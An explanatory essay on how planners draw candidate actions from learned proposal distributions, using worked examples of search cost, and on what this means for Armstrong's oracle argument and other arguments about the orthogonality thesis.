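# Learned proposal distributions in planning: where a planner's competence comes from

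## Predictors, objectives and the source of candidate actions

In artificial intelligence, a planner is a system that chooses what to do by comparing the predicted results of several possible actions. Chess programs and many robots work this way. Planners are usually described as having three parts. An outcome predictor, also called a world model, takes a situation and a candidate action or plan and predicts what would follow. An objective scores outcomes, which determines what the planner aims for. A search runs candidates through the predictor and the objective and keeps the one with the best score.

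Take a delivery robot at a depot, with a parcel for an address across town. It has three routes on its list, and its predictor returns these figures for a weekday morning:

| Route | Minutes | Battery used | Pedestrians passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High Street | 11 | 9% | 80 |
| Canal path | 14 | 6% | 20 |
| Ring road | 16 | 12% | 5 |

If the objective is speed, the search returns High Street. If it is saving battery, the search returns the canal path, and if it is avoiding collisions with people, the ring road. Changing the objective requires no retraining, because the predictor returns the same nine numbers each time and only the scoring rule changes. This is the attraction of the three-part description, and it suggests the more ambitious idea that, with a good enough predictor and a generic search, one could supply any objective and get a capable agent for it.

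### Where the list of routes came from

The table starts with three routes already selected from a very large set. A trip past twenty junctions with three exits each allows about 3.5 billion sequences of turns, nearly all of them useless, and each further junction triples the number. The predictor only forecasts the outcome of a route it is given, so the three routes have to come from somewhere else. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) write in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* that a robot arm's world model can forecast the result of a sequence of movements, but "it cannot propose actions itself".

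A planner with many possible actions therefore needs a fourth part, the proposal distribution, which is the probability distribution from which it draws its candidates. Some authors call it an action prior or a policy prior. It can be as crude as picking an exit uniformly at random at every junction, which makes the robot's search a blind search. It can also be a network trained on last year's deliveries, which puts most of its probability on sequences of turns that look like routes. The search depends on coverage, which is how much probability the distribution gives to good plans. If the best route is never among the candidates, the planner cannot choose it, however good its predictor and objective are.

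With all four parts in place, one decision looks like this:

draw a₁, …, a_N from q(a | s), then choose the aᵢ with the highest U(f(s, aᵢ))

Here s is the situation, q the proposal distribution, f the predictor and U the objective. The search consists of drawing candidates from q and choosing among them. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook-length survey, Murphy (2024) calls the simplest version random shooting, where the planner tries N sequences and keeps the best. A common refinement is the cross-entropy method. The planner draws candidates from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, scores them, fits a new Gaussian to the top few, and repeats. The proposals improve from round to round within a single decision, but the first round still needs a starting distribution.

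The robot-arm system in *PILOT* (Liu, Cui and Desingh, 2026) keeps the four parts unusually separate. The predictor is a world model, the objective is the distance between the predicted scene and a target image, both compressed by an image network, and the search is the cross-entropy method. A separate network makes the starting proposal by turning camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The planner centres its first Gaussian on those movements rather than executing them directly, and can move away from them when the world model predicts a better result elsewhere. A comparison version leaves out the proposal network and starts from a Gaussian centred on zero.

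### Policies and value functions

That movement-producing network is a policy. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, defines a policy as a mapping from the task and the history of observations and actions to a probability distribution over actions. At the depot gate, the robot's policy might give 0.7 to turning left, 0.25 to going straight on and 0.05 to turning right. The robot can act on these probabilities directly, sampling a turn at each junction until it arrives, with no predictor and no search. Alternatively, a planner can sample fifty complete routes from the policy and score them, using the policy as a proposal distribution. Because the network is the same in both cases, papers often fail to distinguish the two terms.

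A value function is a learned estimate of how well things will go from a given state. Formally, it is the expected sum of future rewards when the agent follows some policy π:

V_π(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where γ, between 0 and 1, is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the robot loses one point per minute and γ is 1. If the canal bridge is eight minutes from the depot and the rest of the trip usually takes six, then the value of standing at the bridge is −6. The search can now stop at the bridge and score the half-route as −8 − 6 = −14, without simulating the remaining streets.

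The bridge's value of −6 depends on the speed objective. If the robot instead lost a point for each percent of battery it used, the value might be −2. So a learned value function always has an objective built in, unlike the predictor in the table.

Strong game programs use both devices. In AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, one network outputs a policy and a value for each position. Murphy explains that the policy controls the breadth of the search by steering it to a few promising moves, while the value controls its depth by estimating the outcome without searching the rest of the game.

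### How far a distribution has moved

Training changes a proposal distribution, and so does any procedure that selects among its samples. The standard measure of the size of this change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, weighted by the new probabilities, of the logarithm of the ratio of each outcome's new probability to its old one. The result is in nats if the logarithms are natural and in bits if they are base 2.

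Suppose the untrained robot turns left or right at the gate with equal probability, and the trained robot turns left nine times in ten. Then

KL(new ‖ old) = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats

or about 0.53 bits. A robot that always turned left would be at ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats, exactly one bit. For independent choices the divergences add up, so twenty junctions that each shifted from even odds to nine in ten would come to about 7.4 nats.

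The measure isn't symmetric, so swapping old and new in the example gives 0.511 nats instead of 0.368. It is infinite if the new distribution gives any probability to an outcome that had zero probability under the old one. It measures the size of a change, not whether the change is an improvement. If the robot had learned to turn *right* nine times in ten, into a dead end, its distribution would also have changed by 0.368 nats.

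### Goal-neutral parts

A part of a planner is goal-neutral if neither its inputs nor the quantities it learned to output depend on the objective. The predictor in the table is goal-neutral because the canal path takes 14 minutes whether or not anyone is in a hurry. In Zhu's definitions, the policy takes the task as an input, but the dynamics model (the predictor) normally does not. This assumes that once the action is fixed, what happens next does not depend on the agent's goal.

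Some predictors depend on the planner's objective. MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, learns its own model of the game, which DeepMind trained to predict rewards, values and good moves, so the model is tied to winning from the start. A predictor can also depend on the objective more weakly, through its training data. One trained only on fast deliveries may have the right inputs and outputs and still make poor forecasts for quiet back streets. Liu and colleagues trained their world model on task demonstrations plus about five hours of unstructured play, in which a person moved the arm around with no task in mind. The play data should make the predictor more broadly usable.

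A uniform random draw over turns is also goal-neutral. It is much less clear whether a *learned* proposal distribution can be, because it is learned from a record of behaviour, and whoever produced that record was usually pursuing a goal.

### Direct and amortised optimisation

Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022), a post written at the AI safety company Conjecture, distinguishes two ways of finding a good action. Direct optimisation computes an answer for the current situation when the choice has to be made. For example, the robot at the depot door runs five hundred routes through its predictor and takes the best one. Amortised optimisation does most of the computation beforehand. Engineers collect many situations with good solutions to them, and train a function to map each situation to a good solution. The robot then evaluates the function once to choose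 its route. *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* (Millidge, Tschantz and colleagues, 2020) drew an earlier version of this distinction, and Murphy's distinction between decision-time planning and background planning is similar.

To amortise computation is to spread it over many problems. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) gives an example from image modelling in which a trained network took 0.4 milliseconds over a batch of 1,024 problems, whereas solving them from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds. The drawback is that a fully amortised model, as Amos defines it, does not access the objective, which influences the model only during training.

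For the delivery robot this matters as soon as somebody changes their mind. Suppose the city asks for routes with fewer pedestrians. A robot that plans directly gets a new scoring rule and takes the ring road on its next trip. A robot running on an amortised policy for speed carries on up the High Street until somebody retrains it, because there is no scoring rule in it to replace. (One can give the policy the goal as an extra input, but then training has to cover the goals one will later want.)

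Millidge also expects direct and amortised optimisers to respond differently to more computing power. A direct optimiser can search further and, in the limit, finds the best solution. An amortised one fits the solutions in its training data more closely, which does not help if none of them is good enough. A commenter on the post objected that this depends on how the computing power is used, since it could also generate more experience and so improve the dataset. That seems right, and it makes the contrast less sharp, but an amortised system still depends on where its examples came from in a way that a direct one does not.

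Most working planners combine planning with a learned policy or value function. Millidge notes that the learned component is usually used to initialize the planner, and AlphaGo is a well-known example. *Evaluating Model-Based Planning and Planner Amortization for Continuous Control* (Byravan et al., 2022) applied this approach to simulated locomotion, using a learned policy to supply proposals to a planner that replans as it goes. The balance can also shift during learning. The algorithm in *Control as Hybrid Inference* (Tschantz, Millidge et al., 2020) relies on planning early on and converges to acting from its policy once it has enough data.

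The proposal distribution is the amortised part of such a system, and the search over its samples is the direct part.

### What the proposals might contain

When a planner combines a learned proposal network with a predictor, it is hard to tell which is responsible for good performance. If the robot takes High Street and arrives in eleven minutes, the predictor may have correctly ranked that route above hundreds of poor alternatives. Or the network may have put High Street at the top of a list of three decent routes, in which case almost any scorer would have sufficed. Byravan and colleagues encountered a version of this problem. They found that planning with learned proposals could clearly outperform model-free policy learning, but that well-tuned policies without a planner were strong competitors.

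One can investigate how much of a planner's competence lies in its proposals by replacing one part of the planner and leaving the others alone. *Benchmarking Generative Trajectory Models for Active-Inference Control* (2026) eliminates prediction error by using a physics simulator as the predictor, then compares five families of learned proposal model, each with 128 candidates per decision. Alrasheed and colleagues instead keep a policy's proposals and change the predictor that ranks them, using a trained world model, an untrained one and the simulator itself. One can also run the policy without search, or run the search blind.

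The proposals may also already carry information about the goal. The network that generates them can receive it as an input. The action generator in *SAGE* (2026), another planner built on a world model, receives both the final goal and the next intermediate state to reach, while the policy in *PILOT* receives the written instruction but not the intermediate target image. Training can also build in a goal when none is given as an input. If the delivery robot's network learned from a year of rushed deliveries, its three suggestions may be the three fastest routes. A planner told to avoid pedestrians would then pick the emptiest of those three, and would never score a towpath through the cemetery that takes half an hour and passes nobody.

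The source of a planner's candidate actions matters for the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent it is. One argument for the thesis starts with a machine that only predicts, then adds a search and a freely chosen objective. The argument works only if something supplies good candidate actions for whichever objective is chosen.

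## Armstrong's oracle: attaching any goal to a machine that predicts

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) named the orthogonality thesis and defended it against the assumption that a very intelligent machine would want roughly what intelligent people want. He pictures intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph, with a possible agent at almost every point. For example, a highly intelligent agent could care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay.

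By "intelligence" Bostrom means something like skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, so his thesis implies that planning skill should combine freely with any goal. That is harder to believe if planning skill consists partly of learned suggestions that suit some goals better than others. One could reply that each combination of intelligence and goal belongs to a different agent with different suggestions, and Bostrom's claim is modest enough to allow this. He explains in a footnote that the thesis concerns logical possibility, and that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal might still be hard in practice.

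Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, defends a narrower thesis: "High-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals". He leaves out agents of low intelligence because any agent can be made less efficient. He also excludes two kinds of goal. Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence, and an agent that wished to be much less efficient, for example, would not stay intelligent for long. Other goals are too complex to use. An agent cannot function if its goal takes five planets' worth of material to describe, or if it needs twenty years each time it checks what its goal is.

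Armstrong considers whether such agents can exist in theory and whether people could build them. On the second question he does not claim a proof, and argues only that high intelligence constrains final goals extremely little. He defines levels of intelligence by performance. A human-level AI does any task at least as well as an average person. A superhuman AI beats the best human at all or almost all tasks, so it would do the best research and write the most successful novels.

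### The construction

The oracle argument comes in a section called "Oracles show the way". Armstrong is arguing against two views about the superintelligent machines people might design. One, which he calls convergence, is that they would all have one of a small set of goals. The other, incompleteness, is that there are large categories of goals they could not have. His argument runs as follows:

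1. Suppose people can build an oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world, including what a given decision would probably lead to.
2. Take a human-level AI with goal G. Armstrong has already argued that human-level AIs could have almost any goal a person can understand.
3. The human-level AI asks the oracle what the results of various actions would be.
4. It takes the action whose predicted result best serves G.
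5. The two machines together are a superintelligent AI with goal G.

If this is right, anyone who thinks that no superintelligence could have goal G must also think that nobody can build an oracle.

The oracle predicts outcomes for the pair, G is the pair's objective, and the human-level AI proposes the candidate actions. Armstrong's published wording leaves this implicit, but a 2012 draft, *General purpose intelligence*, states that the human-level AI "will go through possible actions" and have the oracle check the outcomes. Since this AI already has goal G, its suggestions can be suited to G, though they are still those of a human-level mind.

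Armstrong nearly identifies the difficulty in his next paragraph, where he says that any superintelligence must be able to look ahead, "design actions", predict their consequences and choose the best. The oracle can look ahead and predict, and choosing is easy once the predictions are made, but the human-level AI has to design the actions.

### How good the pair would be

In some tasks this hardly matters. A chess player usually has a few dozen legal moves, so the human-level AI can ask the oracle about every one, and if the oracle is accurate, the pair would play perfectly.

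One of Armstrong's own examples of superhuman performance is writing the most successful novels. Suppose the human-level AI writes fifty manuscripts, and the oracle returns the exact number of copies each would sell. Publishing the one that would sell the most is better than publishing one at random, and no human publisher can forecast sales that accurately. But an average writer could have written any of the fifty, and forecasting their sales does not produce a better book.

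The human-level AI could use the oracle more cleverly by changing one sentence at a time and keeping each change that raises the predicted sales. Over many thousands of questions, this might change the manuscript a great deal. The method gets stuck when an improvement needs many changes that only help together. For example, moving the murder from chapter twenty to chapter two makes the book worse until the AI has rewritten everything in between.

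It could also ask for the plan itself, such as which text would sell the most copies if published next spring. That is a question about the world, so Armstrong's definition of an oracle seems to cover it. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopedia article by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, distinguishes two questions of this kind for an agent that wants paperclips: how many paperclips a given policy would produce, and how to find a policy that would produce many. Both have factual answers, but the first calls for a prediction and the second for a search. An oracle that can answer the second question for any G already contains a good planner for any G, which is what the argument was supposed to show is possible.

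A user could instead ask the oracle, less directly, what a great novelist would write if commissioned to write the book. The oracle would then supply expert suggestions by predicting what an expert would write. This could work very well for goals that skilled people have pursued, but for a goal that nobody has pursued, the oracle would have to predict the result of a search that nobody has carried out.

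I think the pair would still exceed human level at some tasks. A lot of research is slow because experiments are slow, and a human-level AI that could replace each experiment with a question to the oracle would probably outpace any laboratory. It could also build on its own results, as scientists do, and reach designs it would not have thought of at the start. So the pair would be superhuman where there are few options, where feedback guides the next attempt, or where the bottleneck is knowledge, but it might not be where the bottleneck is having the right idea. Step 5 therefore does not follow from the oracle's accuracy alone, and a person could consistently accept that oracles are possible while doubting that a superintelligence is possible for every goal.

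The same gap affects Armstrong's remark that, on his opponents' view, agents would lose their general skill at planning if their goals changed. It would be very odd for a change of goal to make an agent worse at prediction, but less odd for it to make the agent worse at designing actions. A chess program told to lose as quickly as possible would apply the rules as accurately as before, but its policy network would still mostly propose moves that help to win.

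### The same division in a recent design

Scientist AI, a design from Yoshua Bengio's organisation LawZero, divides the work in much the same way. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a Predictor that estimates how probable statements are without favouring any of the outcomes that could follow from its answers. Any agency the system needs goes into a scaffold of explicit code around the Predictor. According to *AI Safety* (2026), the scaffold receives the goal, develops a plan and proposes actions, such as deploying a software patch. If the predicted risk of harm is too high, the system withholds the action.

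Bengio and colleagues want this arrangement to provide safety, not to prove anything about orthogonality. A safety filter only has to reject bad candidates, so the Predictor can serve as one even though it generates no candidates itself. That limitation would matter for the capability of the whole system. They place any creative thought a task needs in the scaffold too.

On hard questions, their Predictor can work with an Explainer, a "learned amortized proposal model" that suggests intermediate statements for the Predictor to evaluate, such as the steps of a proof sketch for a mathematical conjecture. So a good oracle may itself depend on a learned proposal distribution, in this case over ideas that bear on a question.

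### Planners that consider every action

Armstrong's paper also describes two agents that avoid the problem by leaving nothing off the list. AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. It predicts with ξ, a weighted mixture of all computable hypotheses about its environment, and picks its next action aₖ by

aₖ = argmax_{aₖ} Σ_{xₖ} max_{aₖ₊₁} Σ_{xₖ₊₁} … max_{a_m} Σ_{x_m} (rₖ + … + r_m) ξ(xₖ … x_m | h, aₖ … a_m)

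Here h is the history so far, each x is something the agent perceives, including a reward r, and m is the last step it plans for. The sums average over what the agent might perceive, and each max picks the best action at that step. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter describes this as a tree search through the agent's whole life, "up to its death". Every max runs over all the available actions, so AIXI doesn't need a proposal distribution. But it generally needs unlimited computation for each new input, as Jürgen Schmidhuber points out in *Goedel Machines*.

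The other agent is obedient and has an adviser modelled on Laplace's demon, the imaginary being that can calculate the whole future from the laws of physics. Armstrong imagines this adviser as a supercomputer outside the agent's universe, with arbitrarily large computing power. It can work through everything the agent might do, so the agent does not have to think of good options itself.

AIXI supports the thesis a little less directly than Armstrong first wrote. A commenter on the 2012 draft objected that AIXI can maximise only a reward signal, or some other function of what it senses, and cannot have a goal about the outside world without major rewriting. Armstrong accepted the correction, and the published paper says instead that one can pair any measurable goal with a reward signal.

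Self-AIXI is a theoretical variant of AIXI that Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) explains that it predicts its own future behaviour instead of searching over all action sequences. At each step it picks the action that looks best, assuming it will then act as it predicted. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) treats this replacement of search with a learned policy as the extreme case of a common technique, in which a learned policy narrows a tree search.

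*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proves that agents that plan k steps ahead in this way do not always converge to the best behaviour. In the counterexample, the agent can go up or down, and its model of itself predicts that after k steps it will go back to "up" forever, which earns no reward. Going down therefore never looks worthwhile, so the agent always goes up, which is the worse choice. The average novelist with an oracle could get stuck in the same way. If it asks how the book would sell with a bold new opening and the rest written in its usual way, the oracle may correctly predict poor sales, and the novelist will drop the opening.

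The proof relies on a deliberately awkward starting belief, so it shows that the failure is possible, not that it is common. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) reports that Catt and colleagues relied on unjustified assumptions in their original proof that Self-AIXI becomes optimal in the long run. The paper restores a little blind search by having the agent take a uniformly random action with a small fixed probability, and proves that the agent then becomes nearly optimal in the long run.

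Armstrong knows that AIXI and the demon are impossible in practice, so he extends the argument to AIs that could exist in our world. He supposes that an AIXI-like agent with goal G is asked to design such an AI to pursue G. The agent would find the most effective one. This argument does not need suggestions that work for every goal, because the designer can give each AI suggestions that suit its own G.

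The oracle argument leaves open how good the best AI for G would be. To settle that, Armstrong lists what anyone who denies the thesis must believe about some goal G. They must believe, for example, that a society with huge resources and a million years could not design an efficient AI with goal G, and that no pattern of reinforcement learning could train one. They must also believe that a rich and highly motivated society could not achieve G itself. These claims are hard to believe for most goals, and I think the list supports the thesis better than the oracle does.

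### Millidge's objection

In *Orthogonality is expensive*, Beren Millidge distinguishes two ideas that people often confuse. Orthogonality in design means that people can build an artificial general intelligence (AGI) to optimise for any goal. Orthogonality at runtime means that a single AGI can switch between arbitrary goals while it operates. Millidge objects to treating the runtime version as the normal case.

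A planner with fully separate parts has runtime orthogonality. Many systems trained by reinforcement learning do not, because a policy that suits one reward function may be very bad under another. Such a system's knowledge of the world can also be specialised to its reward. Millidge gives the example of the original deep Q-learning networks, which were trained end to end on reward. A network trained this way learns only what matters for its reward, and nobody can later recover the information it ignored from it.

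People build agents like this because amortised planning takes much less computation to run. A fully flexible agent also has to learn and store information that is useless for its current goal but might matter for another, and it has to give up shortcuts that work for only one task. Millidge therefore sees full separation as one end of a trade-off, with humans and powerful deep learning systems somewhere in the middle.

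Armstrong's pair is among the more demanding. Its oracle must be accurate about anything a goal G might require, from metallurgy to what readers of novels like. And for each new G, somebody has to find a human-level AI with that goal and reasonable ideas about how to pursue it.

### The replies

The main reply is that the orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how many resources they require. One commenter wrote that the thesis is only that intelligence and goals need not be tied together. Under the LessWrong copy of *Orthogonality is expensive*, another argued that the agents in question only have to be able to exist, and need not resemble each other at all, let alone be identical apart from a small piece of data labelled "goals". That commenter still agreed with the substance of the post. Given equal computing power, one agent will almost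 certainly know more about metallurgy and another more about prime numbers, because they have different goals.

Millidge originally put the distinction between design and runtime in a footnote. When a reader complained that design was the core of the thesis, he agreed to move the distinction into the main text and said he needed a better name for his subject, perhaps "well factoredness".

If the thesis is about design, a designer can train new proposals for each goal. Suppose the delivery company from the earlier example wants its robots to avoid pedestrians. It can train a new network on quiet routes, perhaps using a slow search to find the first examples. The new robot could be as competent as the old one and have a different goal, although neither could do the other's job. Armstrong's list already includes this case under reinforcement learning. Each goal requires its own training run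 and some way to score progress towards it.

Another commenter suggested that foundation models, large models trained on very broad data, have a more limited orthogonality: they are good at pursuing any goal that is plausible under their training data, which includes most goals that people might have. This is consistent with treating the model as a proposal distribution. A model trained on text by people with thousands of different aims should cover plans for those aims reasonably well, and plans for a goal that no writer has ever had much less well.

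### Existence and tractability

Arbital distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the thesis. In the weak form, at least one possible agent pursues the given goal. The strong form also requires that "the agent is as tractable as the goal", so building a mind around the goal adds no difficulty beyond that of achieving it. Yudkowsky illustrates the strong form by imagining that aliens offer people a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of paperclips. Under the strong form, an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could be at least as good at making them as an equally able agent working for the money.

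Millidge's objection does not affect the weak form, but the weak form claims little. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for defending only the theoretical possibility and then talking as if intelligence and goals were statistically unrelated. In the author's small poll, 14 of 16 people took the thesis to mean that there is no relationship or only an extremely weak one. When the author reworded the question, 10 of 13 chose options about theoretical possibility.

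The strong form also mostly holds. It counts the search for good policies as part of the goal's own difficulty, and the person working for the aliens needs ideas about how to make paperclips just as much as an agent that wants paperclips does. The objection does weaken a claim that goes beyond both forms, that one trained system could take any objective at runtime and pursue it equally well. The oracle construction makes this look easy to achieve because the oracle can stay the same while G changes.

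The strong form of the orthogonality thesis would be in doubt if some goals made an agent less efficient for reasons unrelated to how hard they are to achieve. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised this possibility in the comments on Arbital. He wrote that it may be impossible to steer generic behaviour towards a goal that is not already built into it. If a system uses only 0.0000001% of its storage and internal communication for its goal, the goal cannot shape the finer details of what it does. He thought the only robust argument for orthogonality was the one based on agents with unlimited computation, such as AIXI, and that this argument "doesn't speak to efficiency".

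Yudkowsky proposed counting the thesis as true if a paperclip maximiser could be about 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources. Christiano wanted the gap to shrink towards zero as systems became more sophisticated, but he did not think a 5% gap would matter much. In his toy model, two projects race, and the productivity of each varies randomly by a factor of about two. The project with a 5% handicap still wins about 48% of the time. He was more worried about misjudging the size of the gap. He wrote that it is easy to argue that one approach to AI is 10% as effective as another when it is really 0.0001% as effective. For a planner without suitable proposals, the size of the gap depends on how quickly the computation needed for blind search grows.

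## A combination lock: how the cost of blind search grows

A keypad lock opens for a single 20-digit code, with each digit from 0 to 9. A planner searching for the code has a perfect predictor, which correctly forecasts whether any given code would open the lock. The planner's objective assigns 1 to an open lock and 0 to a closed one. With the predictor and objective fixed, only the proposal distribution can vary.

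If the planner picks every digit uniformly at random, it searches blindly among 10²⁰ codes. At a billion predictions a second, checking them all would take about 3,200 years. Faster hardware helps little, because each extra digit multiplies the work by ten. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only three more digits in the same time.

If the planner has a learned proposal distribution with a 0.5 chance of picking the right digit at each step, a complete code is right with probability 0.5²⁰, about one in a million. The planner then needs about a million samples on average, which takes a millisecond. With a 0.9 chance per digit, it needs about eight samples.

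### One over the probability

The general rule takes one line to derive. Suppose each sample succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and let E be the expected number of samples up to and including the first success. The planner always draws one sample, and with probability 1 − p it is back where it started. So

E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p

The number of samples the planner needs varies a lot. It has about a 63% chance of opening the lock within 1/p samples and about a 95% chance within 3/p, where p is the probability that a single sample opens the lock. If several codes open the lock, p is the sum of their probabilities.

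The rule also lets us roughly divide the credit between proposals and search. Singling out one code among 10²⁰ takes log₂ 10²⁰ ≈ 66.4 bits of information. If the proposals make the right code 2ᵏ times as likely as it is under uniform guessing, they supply k of those bits, and the search has to supply the rest.

| Chance of the right digit | Expected samples | Bits from the proposals | Bits left for the search |
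| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 (blind) | 10²⁰ | 0 | 66.4 |
| 0.5 | 1,048,576 | 46.4 | 20.0 |
| 0.9 | 8.2 | 63.4 | 3.0 |

The predictor is perfect in every row. In the last row, about 95% of the information comes from the proposals, and the search only checks a few candidates. The search's share grows with the logarithm of the number of samples, which also limits best-of-N sampling from a language model.

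With good proposals, each step multiplies the number of samples needed by a smaller factor, but the total still grows exponentially with the number of steps. A planner with a 0.9 chance of guessing each digit of a 200-digit code correctly would need about 1.4 billion samples on average to find the whole code.

In this example, the proposals contribute only information about the objective. Suppose the owner changes the code, but the proposals still give probability 0.9 to each old digit and spread the remaining 0.1 evenly over the other nine. Each changed digit multiplies the expected number of samples by 81. One changed digit raises it from 8 to about 670, and two raise it to about 54,000. With ten changed digits, the planner is exactly as slow as blind search. With all twenty changed, it needs about 10³⁹ samples, far more than if it had learned nothing.

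Mixing a learned policy with a uniform one, as described in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues, 2018), limits the damage. If the planner draws half its codes from each, its expected number of tries is at most twice that of the better policy alone. That reduces 10³⁹ tries to 2 × 10²⁰, which is still far too many to be practical.

### Continuous actions

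A robot arm chooses movements from a continuous range, so the chance of hitting any exact value is zero, and what counts is landing close enough. Suppose an action has d dimensions, and in each one an acceptable value covers a fraction ε of the range. A uniformly random action is acceptable with probability ε^d, and a plan of H such actions with probability ε^(dH). The expected number of samples is therefore

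(1/ε)^(dH)

which grows exponentially in the number of action dimensions times the horizon. For seven joints, a window of a tenth of the range and 20 steps, it is 10¹⁴⁰.

Proposals have to be surprisingly precise to fix this. Even with a Gaussian centred on exactly the right value in all 140 places, the planner needs around 10²³ samples if the standard deviation is half the width of the window, because each value has only about a 68% chance of landing inside. Halving the standard deviation raises that chance to about 95% and cuts the number of samples to about 680. Real tasks usually require less precision, since many different movements will pick up a cup and the arm can correct itself along the way.

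*World-Value-Action Model* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version for robots that follow written instructions. Feasible trajectories form a lower-dimensional set within the space of all trajectories, and the share of that space near them shrinks at least as fast as exp(−cH) for some constant c. The paper also shows that a learned generator whose samples are feasible with probability at least 1 − δ beats uniform sampling by a factor of at least (1 − δ)exp(cH). This second result assumes the generator has already been trained, so it quantifies the benefit of good proposals without showing how to learn them.

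The analysis by Li and colleagues suggests that some of the information in proposals could be useful whatever the goal. For example, a trajectory that sends the arm through the table is useless for any goal, so proposals that avoid such trajectories help with all of them. Li and colleagues don't separate this information from information about the specific goal, because their definition of feasibility also includes doing what the instruction asks. They point out that feasible trajectories vary widely in value, and that a single round of sampling may miss the good ones.

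### Searching a tree of actions

The planners so far draw complete plans. Building a tree of possible futures step by step doesn't remove the exponential growth either. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2001) gives a method that needs only a simulator, which takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a randomly drawn next state. From the current state, the planner simulates each of its k actions C times, and it does the same from every state it reaches, down to depth H. It then works back up the tree, averaging over the C outcomes of each action and keeping the best action at each state.

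The running time is of order (kC)^H. It doesn't depend on the number of states, so the method works even if there are infinitely many, because a small random sample of possible next states is enough to estimate an average. But the running time grows exponentially with the horizon H, which can be long. With a discount of 0.9 per step, a planner has to look 44 steps ahead before the remaining rewards are worth less than 1% of the maximum.

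Kearns and colleagues also show that no planner relying only on a simulator can avoid this in general. They prove this with a binary tree of depth H that has one reward at a random leaf, which is equivalent to a combination lock with two choices per step. Finding the reward takes on the order of 2^H simulator calls. Classical dynamic programming makes the opposite tradeoff. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), its computation grows linearly with the number of states and polynomially with the horizon. On the lock, its computation would still grow exponentially with H, because every partial code is a separate state.

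*Graph Sparse Sampling* (Lev-Yehudi and Indelman, 2026) reduces the dependence on the horizon to a polynomial by sharing one set of sampled future states among all the candidate actions. Its guarantee requires regularity, which means roughly that similar states have similar values. The lock violates this condition because a code with nineteen correct digits is worth no more than one with none. The guarantee also requires the sampled actions to include nearly optimal ones, a condition called action coverage, so in large action spaces it depends on the proposals.

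Orseau and colleagues put the proposals directly into the search. Their Levin tree search keeps a list of partial action sequences and always extends the one with the lowest ratio of depth to probability under the policy. If a solution lies at depth d and the policy gives it probability π, the search expands at most

d/π

nodes before finding one. To see why, call this ratio c. When the search reaches the solution, every branch it has explored has a depth of at most c times its probability. The probabilities of separate branches add up to at most 1, so the depths add up to at most c, and there cannot be more nodes than that. For the lock with 0.9 proposals, the limit is about 165 digits tried. This is the one-over-probability rule again, counted in single steps, and it is now a guarantee instead of an average. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026)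 applies the same bound to language models, with intermediate thoughts as the steps.

The test set was 1,000 levels of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. With a uniform policy and a limit of 100,000 expansions per level, the search solved 88 levels. With a neural network policy trained by reinforcement learning, it solved all 1,000. Sampling one sequence of moves from the same network solved only 669, so the search also contributed a good deal in this case.

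LAMA, a conventional planner with no learned policy, also solved every level, using a heuristic that it computes from a simplified version of the puzzle. It expanded 3.2 million nodes in total, while Levin tree search with the learned policy expanded 6.6 million. Almost 4 million of those 6.6 million expansions came from just two levels. On the other 998, Levin tree search expanded fewer nodes than LAMA, 2.7 million against 3.1 million.

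The rule predicts such outliers. If half the problems have p = 0.5 and half have p = 0.001, the expected number of samples, 1/p, averages 501 per problem. Taking the reciprocal of the average probability, about 0.25, would give only four. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) uses the average of 1/p over prompts to measure how well a model covers its best answers, and proves that methods that only sample and evaluate cannot in general avoid the sampling this requires.

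Cleverer exploration can reduce the amount of feedback a learner needs, but it may not reduce the computation. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, study learners that reach a language model only by sampling from it. They show that such a learner can get by with few reward measurements even if the base model covers good responses badly. But the number of samples it has to draw is at least of order

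min{C, exp(R/β)}

where C is the largest ratio between the optimal policy's probability for a response and the base model's, R is the maximum reward, and β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the base model. The bound holds even if the learner can also sample from adjusted versions of the model. Foster and colleagues prove it for a simple family of policies, so other kinds of training might escape it.

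### No free lunch

*No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proves that any two search algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible objectives, so a cleverer generic search doesn't help on average. The average covers every way of assigning scores to the candidates, with each assignment equally likely. The scores seen so far then carry no information about the others, and a search that moves towards higher scores does no better than one that moves towards lower scores. Learned proposals don't improve the average either, since their gains on some objectives are offset by losses on the rest.

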